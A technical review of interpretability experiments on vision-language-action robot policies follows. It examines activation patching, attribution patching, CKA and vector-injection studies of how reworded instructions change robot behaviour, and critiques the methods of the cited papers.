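The robot didn't always need an exact match to succeed. It succeeded in 32.9% of the 417 episodes where the codes matched none of the ten tasks. In another 35 episodes, the encoder produced the right codes followed by an unnecessary second step, and the robot succeeded in all of them.

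Arora and colleagues also trained a version of the policy that received the continuous vectors before they were quantized into discrete codes. On 200 reworded episodes, it succeeded 65.5% of the time, against 77% for the discrete version. The gap was almost the same on canonical instructions, 82% against 93%. Discrete codes made the policy better overall, but this comparison doesn't show that they made it less sensitive to wording.

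Snapping to the nearest code can also turn a small error in the embedding into a different task. When rewordings of "put the bowl on top of the cabinet" used "sideboard" for "cabinet", 32 of 34 received the codes for "put the bowl on the plate". The code for the bowl stayed the same and the five codes for the destination changed. The goal itself was wrong, so no action head could have recovered the cabinet from those codes, and removing a wording direction wouldn't have helped.

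## Does restoring the original goal encoding repair the behaviour?

Removing wording directions edits the reworded sentence's vectors. Researchers can also replace those vectors with the ones from the canonical sentence and test whether the robot then does the task. This is activation patching, a technique from research on language models.

### Patching one run with vectors from another

For the stove task, the procedure goes as follows.

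1. Run the policy on an image with "turn on the stove". Save the action chunk and the internal vectors at every site of interest.
2. Run it on the same image with "switch the stove on" and save that chunk too.
3. Run the rewording again, but at one site overwrite the instruction's vectors with the canonical ones. The rest of the network computes as usual.
4. Measure how much closer the new chunk is to the canonical chunk.
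5. Repeat for every layer and for many pairs of sentences.

Nothing but the wording should differ between the runs, so Yin and Zhang again fix the image, the robot's state and any random noise.

They flatten each chunk into a vector and average the distance between chunks over $B$ pairs of runs:

$$d(x,y)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert a_i^x-a_i^y\rVert$$

The recovery rate is the share of the action gap that the patch removes:

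$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{d(\text{patched},\text{canonical})}{d(\text{reworded},\text{canonical})}$$

In the two-coordinate example from the previous section, the action head's output was 2 for the canonical sentence and −1.2 for the rewording, a distance of 3.2. If a patch moved the rewording's output to 1.9, the remaining distance would be 0.1 and the recovery rate would be $1-0.1/3.2$, or about 97%. The recovery rate is zero if the patch leaves the output unchanged and negative if it moves the output further from the canonical one.

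The formula divides one average by another, so pairs with large gaps dominate the result. Suppose rewording changes one action by 3.0 and another by 0.1, and the patch fully repairs the first but has no effect on the second. The recovery rate is again about 97%.

### One patch in VLA-Adapter

VLA-Adapter's action policy has 24 blocks, each of which reads vectors from the language model. Yin and Zhang replaced the seven instruction-conditioned vectors that enter the last block and left the image features and the robot's state unchanged. This removed 96.8% of the action gap. In full episodes, the success rate under rewording rose from 60% to 96%.

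Yin and Zhang don't say how many episodes those two percentages are based on. If 96% is exact, the number must be a multiple of 25. With 25 episodes, successes would have gone from 15 to 24, and chance would produce such a lopsided change about 1% of the time at most. So the improvement is probably real even with so few episodes, though its size is uncertain.

The other 23 blocks still read the reworded vectors, so the rewording has already influenced the draft action that reaches the last block. The last block, which Yin and Zhang call a "strict bottleneck" for task information, evidently overrides most of that influence.

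Patching takes more work over a full episode than for a single prediction. The language model mixes the instruction with the current image, so canonical vectors saved from the opening frame would soon encode an outdated scene. A clean test needs a fresh canonical pass each time the policy receives a new image.

Yin and Zhang's protocol includes two controls. An identity patch copies a run's own vectors back into it. If the output changes, the patching code has an error. A wrong-task patch puts another task's vectors into a canonical run. At VLA-Adapter's last block, this moved the predicted action towards the inserted task, so the effect of a patch there depends on which task the vectors came from.

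The protocol never copies reworded vectors into a canonical run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of a patch matters. Copying canonical vectors into a reworded run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse patch tests whether the behaviour needs them. If reworded vectors at the last block alone made the robot miss the stove, this would show that changing that one input is enough to cause the failure as well as to repair it.

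A site where a patch works is also not necessarily the best place for a repair. When Yin and Zhang trained only the last block, the policy succeeded 34% of the time with reworded instructions on a set of 100 paired LIBERO-Goal episodes. Training the last four blocks raised this to 49%, still below the original policy's 56%.

### SmolVLA and π0.5

For the other two policies, Yin and Zhang patched the keys and values of the instruction tokens. In attention, a token's key determines how strongly other tokens draw on it, and its value is what they receive. Patching the best single layer recovered 10.5% of the action gap in SmolVLA and 31.3% in π0.5.

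Yin and Zhang infer that these models process the task across many layers. The models' designs make that likely, since π0.5's action tokens read the instruction at 18 layers. If each layer contributed an equal and separate part of the error, patching one would recover about 6%, but patching the best layer in π0.5 recovers considerably more.

The layers may still matter even if recovery is low at every one. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that works only if A and B are both correct. Restoring only A or only B achieves nothing because the other is still wrong, so patching one component at a time would find only C.

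Patching all 18 layers at once would be uninformative because it would guarantee 100% recovery. No trace of the rewording would reach the action tokens, so the policy would in effect be running the canonical instruction. Researchers could learn more by patching groups of layers, such as the first six or the last six, to see how few are enough to repair the behaviour.

Some of the shortfall could come from the patch itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns that a value copied from a clean run may be incompatible with the run that receives it. Patching one layer of π0.5 combines keys and values from the canonical instruction with those from the reworded instruction at the following layer, a combination that never occurred in training. The instructions also differ in length. "Put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet" has nine words and its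 rewording, "place the bottle of wine atop the cabinet", has eight, so copying token vectors from one to the other requires a way to pair them. VLA-Adapter avoids this problem because it always has seven vectors to swap.

The result for π0.5 is also weak evidence about failures, because the policy completes 90% of episodes with Yin and Zhang's rewordings. Most of the action gaps in its average are presumably harmless. SmolVLA completes only 7%, so its gaps matter more, and patching even its best layer leaves almost 90% of the gap. VLA-Adapter is the only policy for which Yin and Zhang report full-episode success after patching.

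Both recovery rates are well below the 50% that Yin and Zhang required of a breakpoint common to all architectures. No model met all of their conditions, and they claim a bottleneck only for VLA-Adapter.

### What a successful patch proves

The VLA-Adapter patch doesn't prove that the correct task information survives the language backbone, although Yin and Zhang write that it "causally proves" this. The canonical vectors already encode the goal, so they would repair the behaviour even if the encoder turned every unfamiliar sentence into the same uninformative vector.

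| Intervention | If the encoder lost the goal | If the goal survived in a shifted form |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in the canonical vectors | The robot recovers | The robot recovers |
| Copy in another task's vectors | The robot turns to the other task | The robot turns to the other task |
| Remove the wording directions | The robot still fails | The robot can recover |

The patch shows that the harmful difference is present in the vectors entering the last block, so it arose there or earlier. It also shows that the last block can act on a good encoding even when the 23 blocks before it received a bad one. This makes it unlikely that most of these failures come from poor control, such as reaching the knob but failing to turn it.

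The patch can't show where in the language model the damage began. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a vector copied from a late layer already includes the effects of clean computation in every earlier layer. The canonical vectors come from a complete canonical pass, so the patch replaces the results of all its steps at once, including the mixing of text with image.

Yin and Zhang may still be right that the goal survives. Removing the wording directions supports their claim, since that edit adds nothing from the canonical sentence. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) caution in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that intervening on a few directions can change a model's behaviour even if those directions are not the feature the model normally uses. The removal is therefore good evidence that the goal was recoverable, but weaker evidence that VLA-Adapter normally uses the 32 directions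 to represent wording.

The two interventions also show that the action gap is only loosely related to success. Removing the wording directions closed about 48% of the gap, by a slightly different measure, and success reached 90%. The patch closed almost all of it, and success reached 96%. The robot only has to get close enough to turn the knob, so a small correction can make a failed episode succeed, while a larger one elsewhere can have no effect on the outcome. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about all-or-nothing measures for this reason and recommend continuous ones for exploring a network.

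### Attribution patching

Activation patching requires a separate run for every site and every input. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a cheaper estimate. Let $a$ be the vectors at some site and $\mathcal{M}$ a number that scores the output. The estimated effect of the patch is the change in the vectors multiplied by the slope of the score:

$$\mathrm{AP}=(a^{\text{canonical}}-a^{\text{altered}})^\top\,\nabla_{a^{\text{altered}}}\mathcal{M}$$

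One run on each instruction and one backward pass, the computation that finds gradients during training, give an estimate for every site in the network.

The estimate assumes that the score changes in a straight line between the two sets of vectors. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identify two situations in which it misses real effects. In the first, the score curve is nearly flat at the altered run's value. Suppose the score equals an attention weight $1/(1+e^{-z})$, with $z=6$ in the altered run and $z=-2$ in the canonical one. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88, but the slope at $z=6$ is 0.0025, so the estimate is $-8\times 0.0025=-0.02$. In the second, a site affects the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects nearly cancel. A small error in estimating either one can then hide the site's real effect. Kramár and colleagues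 recommend using the estimate to pick promising sites and checking those with activation patching.

### Patching π0.5 and GR00T N1.7

Wulff and Cangelosi used both methods on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They drew 10,000 time steps at random from demonstrations of LIBERO-10, the ten long tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, and changed the instruction in five ways, only the first of which is normally a rewording.

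| Change | Example | Same request? |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "mug" becomes "cup" | Usually |
| Broader term (hypernym) | "mug" becomes "drinking vessel" | If nothing else fits the description |
| Reversed direction | "left plate" becomes "right plate" | No |
| Absent object | "mug" becomes "trombone" | No, and the task is impossible |
| Empty text | The instruction disappears | No request remains |

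Some of the synonyms are loose, such as "cabinet" for "drawer" and "kiln" for "stove". The list has no synonym for "microwave", so that word stays unchanged. The "synonym" results therefore mix real rewordings with a few odd requests and some unchanged nouns.

Wulff and Cangelosi patched inside the action expert, at the output of each layer's attention block. Their score $\mathcal{M}$ is the loss used to train flow-matching policies. Take the demonstrator's action chunk $x_1$ and random noise $x_0$, and mix them as $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$. The policy should predict the direction from the noise to the demonstrated action, so with $o$ as the vectors from the vision-language model,

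$$\mathcal{M}=\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t,o)-(x_1-x_0)\rVert^2$$

The effect of an activation patch at layer $\ell$ is the loss with the canonical vectors at that layer minus the loss without them. A negative effect means restoring them brought the prediction closer to the demonstration. The effect is a difference in loss, whereas a recovery rate is a share of the total damage, so it isn't comparable with Yin and Zhang's 31.3% recovery rate for π0.5.

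The demonstration always shows the original task, so a policy that follows instructions should get a higher loss when the instruction names the right plate instead of the left one. A large effect is therefore a good sign when directions are reversed but a bad sign when words are replaced with synonyms. Wulff and Cangelosi accordingly claim only that language influences the action, not that the policies interpret it correctly.

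In attribution patching, reversed directions had the largest effects in the early layers of both models, peaking at layer 1 in π0.5 and at layers 3, 5 and 7 in GR00T N1.7. Effects were stronger overall in GR00T N1.7, mostly in its first ten layers, and were larger for changed nouns than for changed verbs. In π0.5, effects were slightly larger for verbs and appeared in the earliest layers, around layer 6 and after layer 12. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that GR00T N1.7's pattern comes from the layers at which its action module attends to language, but treat this as a hypothesis because the two models differ in many other ways.

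Synonyms had mild effects. But in GR00T N1.7, replacing a noun with the name of an absent object, such as "trombone", had almost the same effect as replacing it with a synonym, such as "cup". The small effect of synonyms is therefore poor evidence that the policy maps them to the right object, since it may hardly use the noun on these frames.

Wulff and Cangelosi then checked selected layers with activation patching. The two methods' results were strongly correlated in GR00T N1.7 ($r=0.946$) but almost uncorrelated in π0.5 ($r=0.089$). Leaving out reversed directions barely changed the π0.5 correlation ($r=0.097$), though the two methods' rankings of the effects then matched somewhat better.

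In π0.5, the two methods' results differed most for reversed directions at layers 2, 3, 5 and 14. Attribution patching gave effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while activation patching gave effects of roughly −0.05 to −0.35. Restoring the original direction word's influence at those layers therefore helped considerably, which attribution patching failed to detect. A curve that is flat at the altered instruction, as in the attention example, would produce this kind of error. Nanda also found that the approximation works badly for large activations, such as the running total that each layer adds to, but well for the outputs of individual attention layers in GPT-2 Small. Wulff and Cangelosi patched at attention outputs, so size alone may not explain the failure in π0.5.

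Wulff and Cangelosi's map of π0.5's important layers comes mainly from attribution patching, so it needs confirmation. They suggest that negative effects in late layers reflect self-repair, in which later components compensate for a disturbance and the altered instruction sometimes fits the demonstration better. But by their formula, that would give a positive effect. The effect is negative in the ordinary case, when the canonical vectors help.

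### Large effects with little change in the vectors

Wulff and Cangelosi also measured how much each altered instruction changed the vectors, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). This method compares patterns of similarity across many inputs. Let row $i$ of $X$ hold the vector for input $i$ under the canonical instruction, and row $i$ of $Y$ the vector under the altered one. The matrices $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$ then record how similar each input is to every other. After centring both to get $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$,

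$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}\tilde K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}^2}}$$

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that this is the cosine of the angle between the two centred matrices. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the pattern of similarities is the same in both.

In GR00T N1.7, reversing the directions in the instruction had some of the largest effects on the action but lowered CKA comparatively little. Other changes to the instruction lowered CKA more, with synonyms lowering it least and empty text most. In π0.5, CKA stayed high and fell visibly only for reversed directions and empty text, so there was no clear case of a change that strongly affected the action but barely affected CKA.

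Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that "left" and "right" have similar vectors because they are the same type of word and occur in similar contexts, so swapping them moves the network's vectors only slightly. That may be right, but CKA could also be high after a large movement. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for "left" and −1 for "right". Swapping the words flips its sign for every input, but two "left" inputs still match each other and differ from a "right" input, so the matrix of similarities doesn't change and CKA is exactly 1.

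CKA also gives little weight to directions in which the vectors vary little. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that CKA's response to a change in one component grows with the square of that component's variance. If two components carry 90% and 10% of the variance, completely scrambling the smaller one lowers CKA only to about 0.99, even if an action head depends heavily on it.

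Centring causes a more serious problem for rewordings. If every rewording adds the same shift to its vector, centring removes the shift and CKA is 1. In the earlier two-coordinate example, adding 3 to the second coordinate for every task would send the robot to the wrong object without lowering CKA. The systematic shift that Yin and Zhang found in VLA-Adapter is partly a uniform shift like this. High CKA under synonyms therefore doesn't show that different wordings produce the same vector, so it would be useful to measure the distance between the paired vectors too.

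### Small synonym effects and large losses of success

Wulff and Cangelosi found that synonyms had only mild effects, but on LIBERO-Para, π0.5 fails on more than a quarter of the rewordings. The two kinds of test differ enough that both results can be true.

The tasks in LIBERO-Para share one scene, taken from LIBERO-Goal. In LIBERO-10, the layout usually reveals the task, so a policy can predict the right movement even if it gets little from the instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi note that LIBERO's constrained layouts probably make the policies look less sensitive to language than they are.

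The images also come from successful demonstrations. In most frames of a long task, the robot is already carrying something or has finished the first step, and the image shows what should happen next. If a synonym sends the policy towards the wrong object only in the 5% of frames where it has to choose what to grasp, the effect averaged over all frames would be a twentieth of its size in those frames, even though they determine whether the episode succeeds.

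In a full episode, the wrong choice would also affect every later image and prediction. Wulff and Cangelosi's test returns to the demonstrator's path at every sampled step, so errors can't build up. They propose full-episode tests as future work, and running them on LIBERO-Goal would make the results directly comparable with LIBERO-Para.

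## Does inserting another goal redirect the policy?

Copying in the canonical vectors can repair a failed episode even if those vectors don't encode a goal. Suppose the vectors for "turn on the stove" encode only a movement, such as reaching to a certain point and turning the wrist. The stove is in nearly the same place in every LIBERO-Goal episode, so inserting that movement would turn it on just as reliably as inserting the goal.

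To test whether the inserted vectors encode a goal or a movement, researchers can run the policy on "turn on the stove", insert the vectors from "put the bowl on the plate", and move the bowl to a new spot. If the vectors encode a goal, the robot should pick up the bowl from its new spot. If they encode a movement, the hand should go to the bowl's old position and close on nothing. If the robot keeps trying to turn on the stove, those vectors don't determine which task it does.

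In the experiments below, the robot gets a canonical instruction, a changed-goal instruction or meaningless filler, but never a rewording, and the researchers supply vectors from another run. So the results show what the vectors control, but not how a rewording alters them.

### Swapping what the action expert reads

Chen and colleagues inserted other tasks' vectors into π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO-Object, where every task is to put a named object in a basket. They used all 50 ordered pairs of tasks in which the inserted task's object is also on the instructed task's table, with four episodes per pair. In π0.5, they replaced the keys and values that the action tokens read from the backbone. In GR00T N1.7, they replaced the backbone vectors that the action head reads. They computed the inserted vectors once, from the other task's instruction and first image, and used them for every prediction.

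| Outcome | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand ended nearer the inserted task's object | 109 of 200 | 121 of 200 |
| The same, without insertion | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Robot completed the inserted task | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Robot completed the instructed task | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Pairs redirected in all four episodes | 25 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Pairs redirected in no episode | 21 of 50 | 19 of 50 |

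The inserted state steers the arm. In all 50 pairs, for both models, the hand shifted further towards the inserted task's object than without insertion. But most pairs gave the same outcome in all four episodes, so the 200 episodes are closer to 50 independent tests.

The inserted state also encodes an image of the scene at the start of the other task. The action expert gets images only through the backbone, so it has no information about where the object is on the actual table or whether the gripper is holding it. This would explain why the robot never completed the inserted task.

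The frozen image may also explain the all-or-nothing pattern. If the arm reaches for the place where the inserted image shows the object, whether it ends up near the right object depends on the two layouts. Of the 19 pairs that never redirected GR00T N1.7, 14 also never redirected π0.5, compared with about eight expected by chance, so the outcome evidently depends in part on the pair.

In the control runs, the robot completed the instructed task in all 200 episodes, so these runs presumably used states that the policy updated with each new image. Freezing the instructed task's own state at the first image would show how much freezing alone reduces the success rate.

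A single-prediction version of the experiment removes the image confound. Chen and colleagues reused the 45 LIBERO-Goal cases from their readout of the executed task, in which an altered instruction had led π0.5 to perform another familiar task. They held the image fixed, inserted the last-layer keys and values for each of the ten canonical instructions in turn, and had the model predict one action chunk each time. The resulting change in the action had an average cosine of 0.44 with the inserted task's demonstration, compared with 0.18 for the other tasks' demonstrations. Since the inserted states differed only in the instruction, the instruction must have caused that difference.

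Inserting the original task's last-layer state brought the action chunk closer to that task's demonstration in 87% of cases, but by only 0.018 on average. A small effect is what one would expect from patching one of π0.5's 18 layers. Replacing all layers brought the chunk 0.55 closer, though its first action moved slightly further away.

A test on frames recorded from a real UR5e arm gave a similar result. Swapping only the instruction part of the stored state redirected the predicted action chunk in about three quarters of 48 pairs, while swapping only the image part did so in about a fifth. But the arm didn't carry out these predictions. The full-episode experiment doesn't separate the instruction from the image, and the experiments that do separate them measure only predicted actions.

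### Replaying another task's action computation

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports a more drastic replacement. The researchers recorded a successful episode of task A, then started task B with its own scene and instruction. At every time step, they overwrote the running vectors of π0.5's action expert with the recorded ones, at all 50 action positions in the last two of the expert's 18 layers (16 and 17, counting from zero).

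They scored each result by whether the robot's actions resembled task A or a normal run of task B:

$$\Delta_t=\cos(a_t^{\text{injected}},a_t^{A})-\cos(a_t^{\text{injected}},a_t^{B})$$

The override rate is the share of comparisons with $\Delta_t>0.05$, excluding near-ties ($|\Delta_t|\le 0.05$). The table also shows rates that include them.

| Policy | Override, ties left out | Override, ties counted | Success on the instructed task |
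|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

π0.5 produces almost no ties, so its rate doesn't depend on how the researchers treat them. For X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, the second column also switches to a different measure, the direction in which the hand moves. Only 5.6% of GR00T N1.5's comparisons are ties, too few to explain a drop from 57.0% to 6.7%. The change of measure must account for most of it, or else the episodes do, since the second figure covers 180 of the original 270.

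SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of 78.6% from injecting into its action expert and 25.6% from injecting into its backbone. The fair comparison with π0.5's 99.6% is therefore 78.6%. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* attributes SmolVLA's resistance to the way its backbone and expert layers alternate. But the researchers overwrote π0.5's running vectors completely, while in SmolVLA they could overwrite only what one part of each layer adds to those vectors. The weaker intervention could account for some of the difference.

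A high override rate also doesn't mean the robot completed task A. In one set of 54 episodes with π0.5, injecting the recorded steps in order gave an override rate of 100%, and injecting them in shuffled order still gave 87%. A shuffled recording is unlikely to complete a task, but its actions still point in task A's general direction.

### Goal or stored movement?

The researchers ran the moved-object test on a real UR10e arm, using π0.5 fine-tuned on seven tabletop tasks. The test used two of these tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a gray block on a blue one. When they injected the stacking task while the instruction asked for the toy task, the arm went for the blocks in 26 of 26 trials. When they injected the toy task while the instruction asked for stacking, the arm did the toy task in 18 of 26 trials. In the other eight, it began the toy task but diverted after the gripper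 failed to hold the toy. Without injection, the arm never did the wrong task.

They then moved the injected task's object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the hand went to the old position. If nothing was there, it closed on air, and if the two blocks had changed places, it stacked them in the wrong order.

The injected vectors specified a location to move to, regardless of what was there. The researchers call this a "coordinate-bound motor program". If a vector had meant "pick up the gray block", it should have sent the hand to the gray block, which the cameras still showed. The researchers never shifted the whole scene together, so they note that the coordinates might be relative to the scene rather than to the robot.

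But this result was close to guaranteed, because the last layer of the expert feeds directly into the action. Flow matching adds a series of small steps to its starting noise $\epsilon$. If every step comes from the recording, the steps add up to $a_A-\epsilon_A$, the recorded action minus the recorded noise. Starting from new noise $\epsilon_B$, the policy outputs

$$a=\epsilon_B+(a_A-\epsilon_A)=a_A+(\epsilon_B-\epsilon_A)$$

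This expression doesn't depend on the current image or instruction. If the noise is also the same, the policy outputs exactly the recorded action, as *Not All Features Are Created Equal* confirms. In the arm experiments the researchers reused the noise, so the robot was replaying a recording and couldn't have followed a moved block.

The simulated runs used new noise. In two draws, the new noise changed the action by 2.18 and 3.73, while the action itself had a size of only 1.03. Leftover noise may therefore partly explain the low success rates in simulation. The 99.6% is mainly evidence that the end of the action expert contains the action, which is necessarily true.

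Weaker injections are more informative because they leave the live computation some influence. The researchers blended recorded and live vectors for seven pairs of LIBERO-Goal tasks, running five episodes per pair at each strength.

| Share taken from the recording at each layer | Episodes resembling the recorded task | Success on the instructed task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| 0.25 | 4 of 35 | 19 of 35 |
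| 0.5 | 34 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| 1 | 35 of 35 | 4 of 35 |

The jump at a share of 0.5 is less abrupt than it looks, because blending at two successive layers compounds. Half of the live signal survives layer 16 and half of that survives layer 17, so the result is roughly three quarters recording. At a share of 0.25, the result is a bit less than half recording, and few episodes cross over. The researchers also describe the effect as a gradual bias rather than a switch.

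π0.5 can still adjust to an object's new position, so the policy as a whole does not simply replay coordinates. When given the injected task's instruction without the injection, the UR10e policy reached the moved object. Chen and colleagues also moved the named object by 10 cm in LIBERO-Object while keeping the canonical instruction, and π0.5 followed the object to its new position in 25 of 30 episodes.

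In nine further episodes, they put a different object in the named object's usual place and then shifted it by 10 cm. The policy picked up the wrong object all nine times, but it tracked that object to its shifted position. It seems to have chosen by location and then used its cameras to reach the object. A policy that only replayed motions would have missed the shifted object, and one that followed the object's name would have picked a different one.

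### Backbone or action expert?

If the late expert layers encode the movement, the goal should influence the policy earlier in the network. Injecting states into SmolVLA's expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while injecting them into its backbone mostly made the arm stall until time ran out. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* concludes that the backbone selects the goal and the expert generates the movement. Stalling is weak evidence that the backbone selects the goal, because successfully inserting another goal should redirect the robot. The robot may have stalled because a backbone state recorded in another scene conflicted with everything else the policy was processing.

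A separate experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers replaced the instruction with an equally long filler of function words, so the policy had no goal. They then edited the backbone's vectors at one layer while the images kept updating. For π0.5 and SmolVLA, the edit in the table replaces the filler's vectors with the average vectors under the true instruction. For the other policies, it adds the average difference between the vectors under the true instruction and those under the filler. SmolVLA's tasks come from LIBERO-Object, and the other policies' tasks come from LIBERO-Goal.

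| Successes at the chosen task | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 139/150 | 46/50 | 86/90 | 91/100 | 30/30 |
| Filler | 12/150 | 0/50 | 2/90 | 3/100 | 6/30 |
| Filler, plus the chosen task's edit | 137/150 | 44/50 | 50/90 | 93/100 | 8/30 |
| Filler, plus a random edit of equal size | 6/150 | 0/150 | 3/90 | 10/100 | 6/30 |
| Filler, plus another task's edit | 2/150 | 1/150 | 0/90 | 0/100 | 0/30 |

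In four of the five policies, editing the backbone was enough to make the robot complete a particular task. The tasks in LIBERO-Goal share a scene, so the scene couldn't have determined which task the robot completed. OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action expert, hardly responded to the edit.

Adding a single direction at layer 2 of π0.5's backbone gave 113 successes out of 150. The researchers had found no effect at layers 9 and 13, which suggests that π0.5 processes the instruction in its early layers. SmolVLA needed a different edit at each word position, and one shared direction gave no successes in 150 episodes.

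This still does not demonstrate full redirection. The last row of the table counts successes at the originally chosen task, not at the task that supplied the edit, so it shows that the edits are specific to their tasks but not that the robot switched tasks. The researchers also point out that the edit had no real instruction to compete with. The objects were in the same positions as during recording, so the edit could in principle select a familiar movement rather than an object.

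By contrast, inserting goal information into the expert usually left the robot doing its own task. The researchers took the 20 of the expert's 1,024 dimensions that best separated four LIBERO-Goal tasks and replaced their values at the last layer with those from another task. The robot still did its own task every time in three of the five task pairs, and 67% of the time in a fourth. Copying 15 dimensions linked to movement had just as little effect, so replacing 2% of the vector may be too small a change to matter. The researchers instead interpret the result as evidence that goal and movement occupy separate dimensions. Under either explanation, a classifier could identify the goal from these 20 dimensions, even though replacing them didn't redirect the robot.

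### Gentler edits

Steering methods change a few internal features instead of replacing whole states. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, worked on the feed-forward part of each layer, which computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

Each neuron $i$ has a fixed vector $w_i$ and an activation $f_i(x)$ that depends on the input $x$. Each $w_i$ makes some output words more likely, so the researchers could pick out neurons linked to words like "fast" or "slow". They then held those neurons' activations at a fixed value while the robot worked.

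In OpenVLA on LIBERO's long tasks, "fast" neurons moved the hand about 28% further on average than "slow" neurons did. On a UR5 arm running π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5, "low" neurons lowered the path along which the robot carried a toy penguin. "High" neurons left the path much as it was, and random neurons had little effect. "Slow" neurons reduced the speed of the predicted movements in another task, but "fast" ones hardly changed it. (In that comparison, the robot carried out only the unedited actions.)

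The edits by Häon and colleagues therefore changed the robot's movement but not its goal. The researchers never tested whether the edits would make the robot pick up a different object. The UR5 fine-tuning data included low, high, slow and fast paths, so the edits selected among styles that the policy had already seen.

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines a feature more broadly, as any measurable property of the robot's behaviour, from the size of a movement to the identity of the object it handles. A linear "observer" reads the feature from a layer's vector, much like a probe, and a controller adds a correction. If the observer computes $w^\top x+b$ and the desired reading is $c$, the smallest correction that achieves it is

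$$\Delta x=\frac{c-(w^\top x+b)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Correcting a feature changes the robot's goal if the feature represents which object to pursue, but not if it represents the height of the hand, which affects only movement. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that the controller changed both which object π0.5 chose and how it grasped. If the objects stay in the same places, however, the policy may be choosing a location rather than an object.

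The same source describes COAST, a method by Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) that pushes one layer's vectors towards a subspace typical of successful episodes. It raised success on the instructed task in π0.5, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5. COAST doesn't insert a different goal, so it isn't a redirection test. The gain also doesn't show why the policies had failed, because the push could have steadied a clumsy grasp or restored a lost goal.

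Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing the goal. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that they used learned features to steer which object π0.5 picked up when the instruction was empty.

### Controls for a convincing test

Almost any large disturbance will stop a robot from doing its original task, so failure at the instructed task is weak evidence that the policy was redirected. At π0.5's last two expert layers, random vectors of equal size cut success on LIBERO-Object from 92% to zero. On the two groups of tasks tested, random vectors gave an override rate of 45.5% with ties counted, about the level expected by chance. The recorded vectors had an effect that random ones didn't, though the equation above makes that unsurprising.

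Researchers also need to insert vectors from another run of the same task. If that breaks the behaviour, the insertion itself is causing the failure, for example because the recording and the live episode are no longer aligned in time. π0.5 does fairly well on this check. With activations from the same task, it succeeded in 91.0% of LIBERO-Goal episodes, compared with 93.2% normally, and in 75.2% of the long tasks, compared with 86.0% normally.

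Moving the object can distinguish an inserted goal from a stored movement, but only if the layers after the insertion can still use the current image. Inserting vectors into the last expert layers or freezing the backbone's whole output prevents the policy from tracking the object. Editing the instruction's token positions in an early layer still allows tracking, because the image tokens keep updating.

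Finally, the robot should complete the inserted task, not just move towards its target. Movement towards a bowl could come from a goal, a replayed path or a coincidence of layout, and a cosine can't distinguish between these causes.

| Experiment | Random vectors of equal size | Live images still reach the action expert | Moved object | Completion of the inserted task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone state swap, Chen and colleagues | None reported | No | Not tested separately | Never |
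| Late-expert injection, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* | Near chance | Yes, but can't affect the action | Hand went to the old position | On the real arm, with objects in place |
| Goal restored under filler text, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* | Few successes | Yes | Not tested | In four of five policies |

Two changes would turn the filler experiment into a full redirection test. Researchers could keep "turn on the stove" as the instruction, but add the early-layer edit for "put the bowl on the plate" and move the bowl to a position absent from the recordings. If the robot then found the bowl and put it on the plate, the edit would have encoded a goal. Repeating the test with an edit from "lay the bowl down onto the plate" would show whether a reworded instruction's vectors also encode that goal.

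## Which component is at fault: the encoder, the mixing with the image, or the action head?

Another way to locate a fault is to replace one component, or change its input, and see whether the rewording failures disappear. If they persist, the fault can't lie in that component alone. If they disappear, the change is a remedy, but other components may still be at fault. In the toy model from the first section, an encoder with a smaller shift $\delta$ would reduce the error $W_s\delta$, but so would an action head with a smaller $W_s$.

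Yin and Zhang attribute the failures to the mixing with the image. They argue that encoding the instruction together with a changing image is the "root cause" of the shifts that cause errors in VLA-Adapter's action policy.

### Holding the image still

VLA-Adapter's language model, Qwen, computes the seven instruction-conditioned vectors from the instruction and the current camera image together. The action policy also receives image features separately. Yin and Zhang kept that separate input but gave Qwen the same dummy image at every step, apparently without retraining the policy. Success on LIBERO-Para rose from 46.82% to 61.58%.

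The changing image causes part of the drop in success under rewording. But success with the canonical instructions is 98.2%, so holding the image fixed recovers less than a third of that drop. The size of the gain also depends on which image is used, since a fixed natural image raised success by only 7.17 points.

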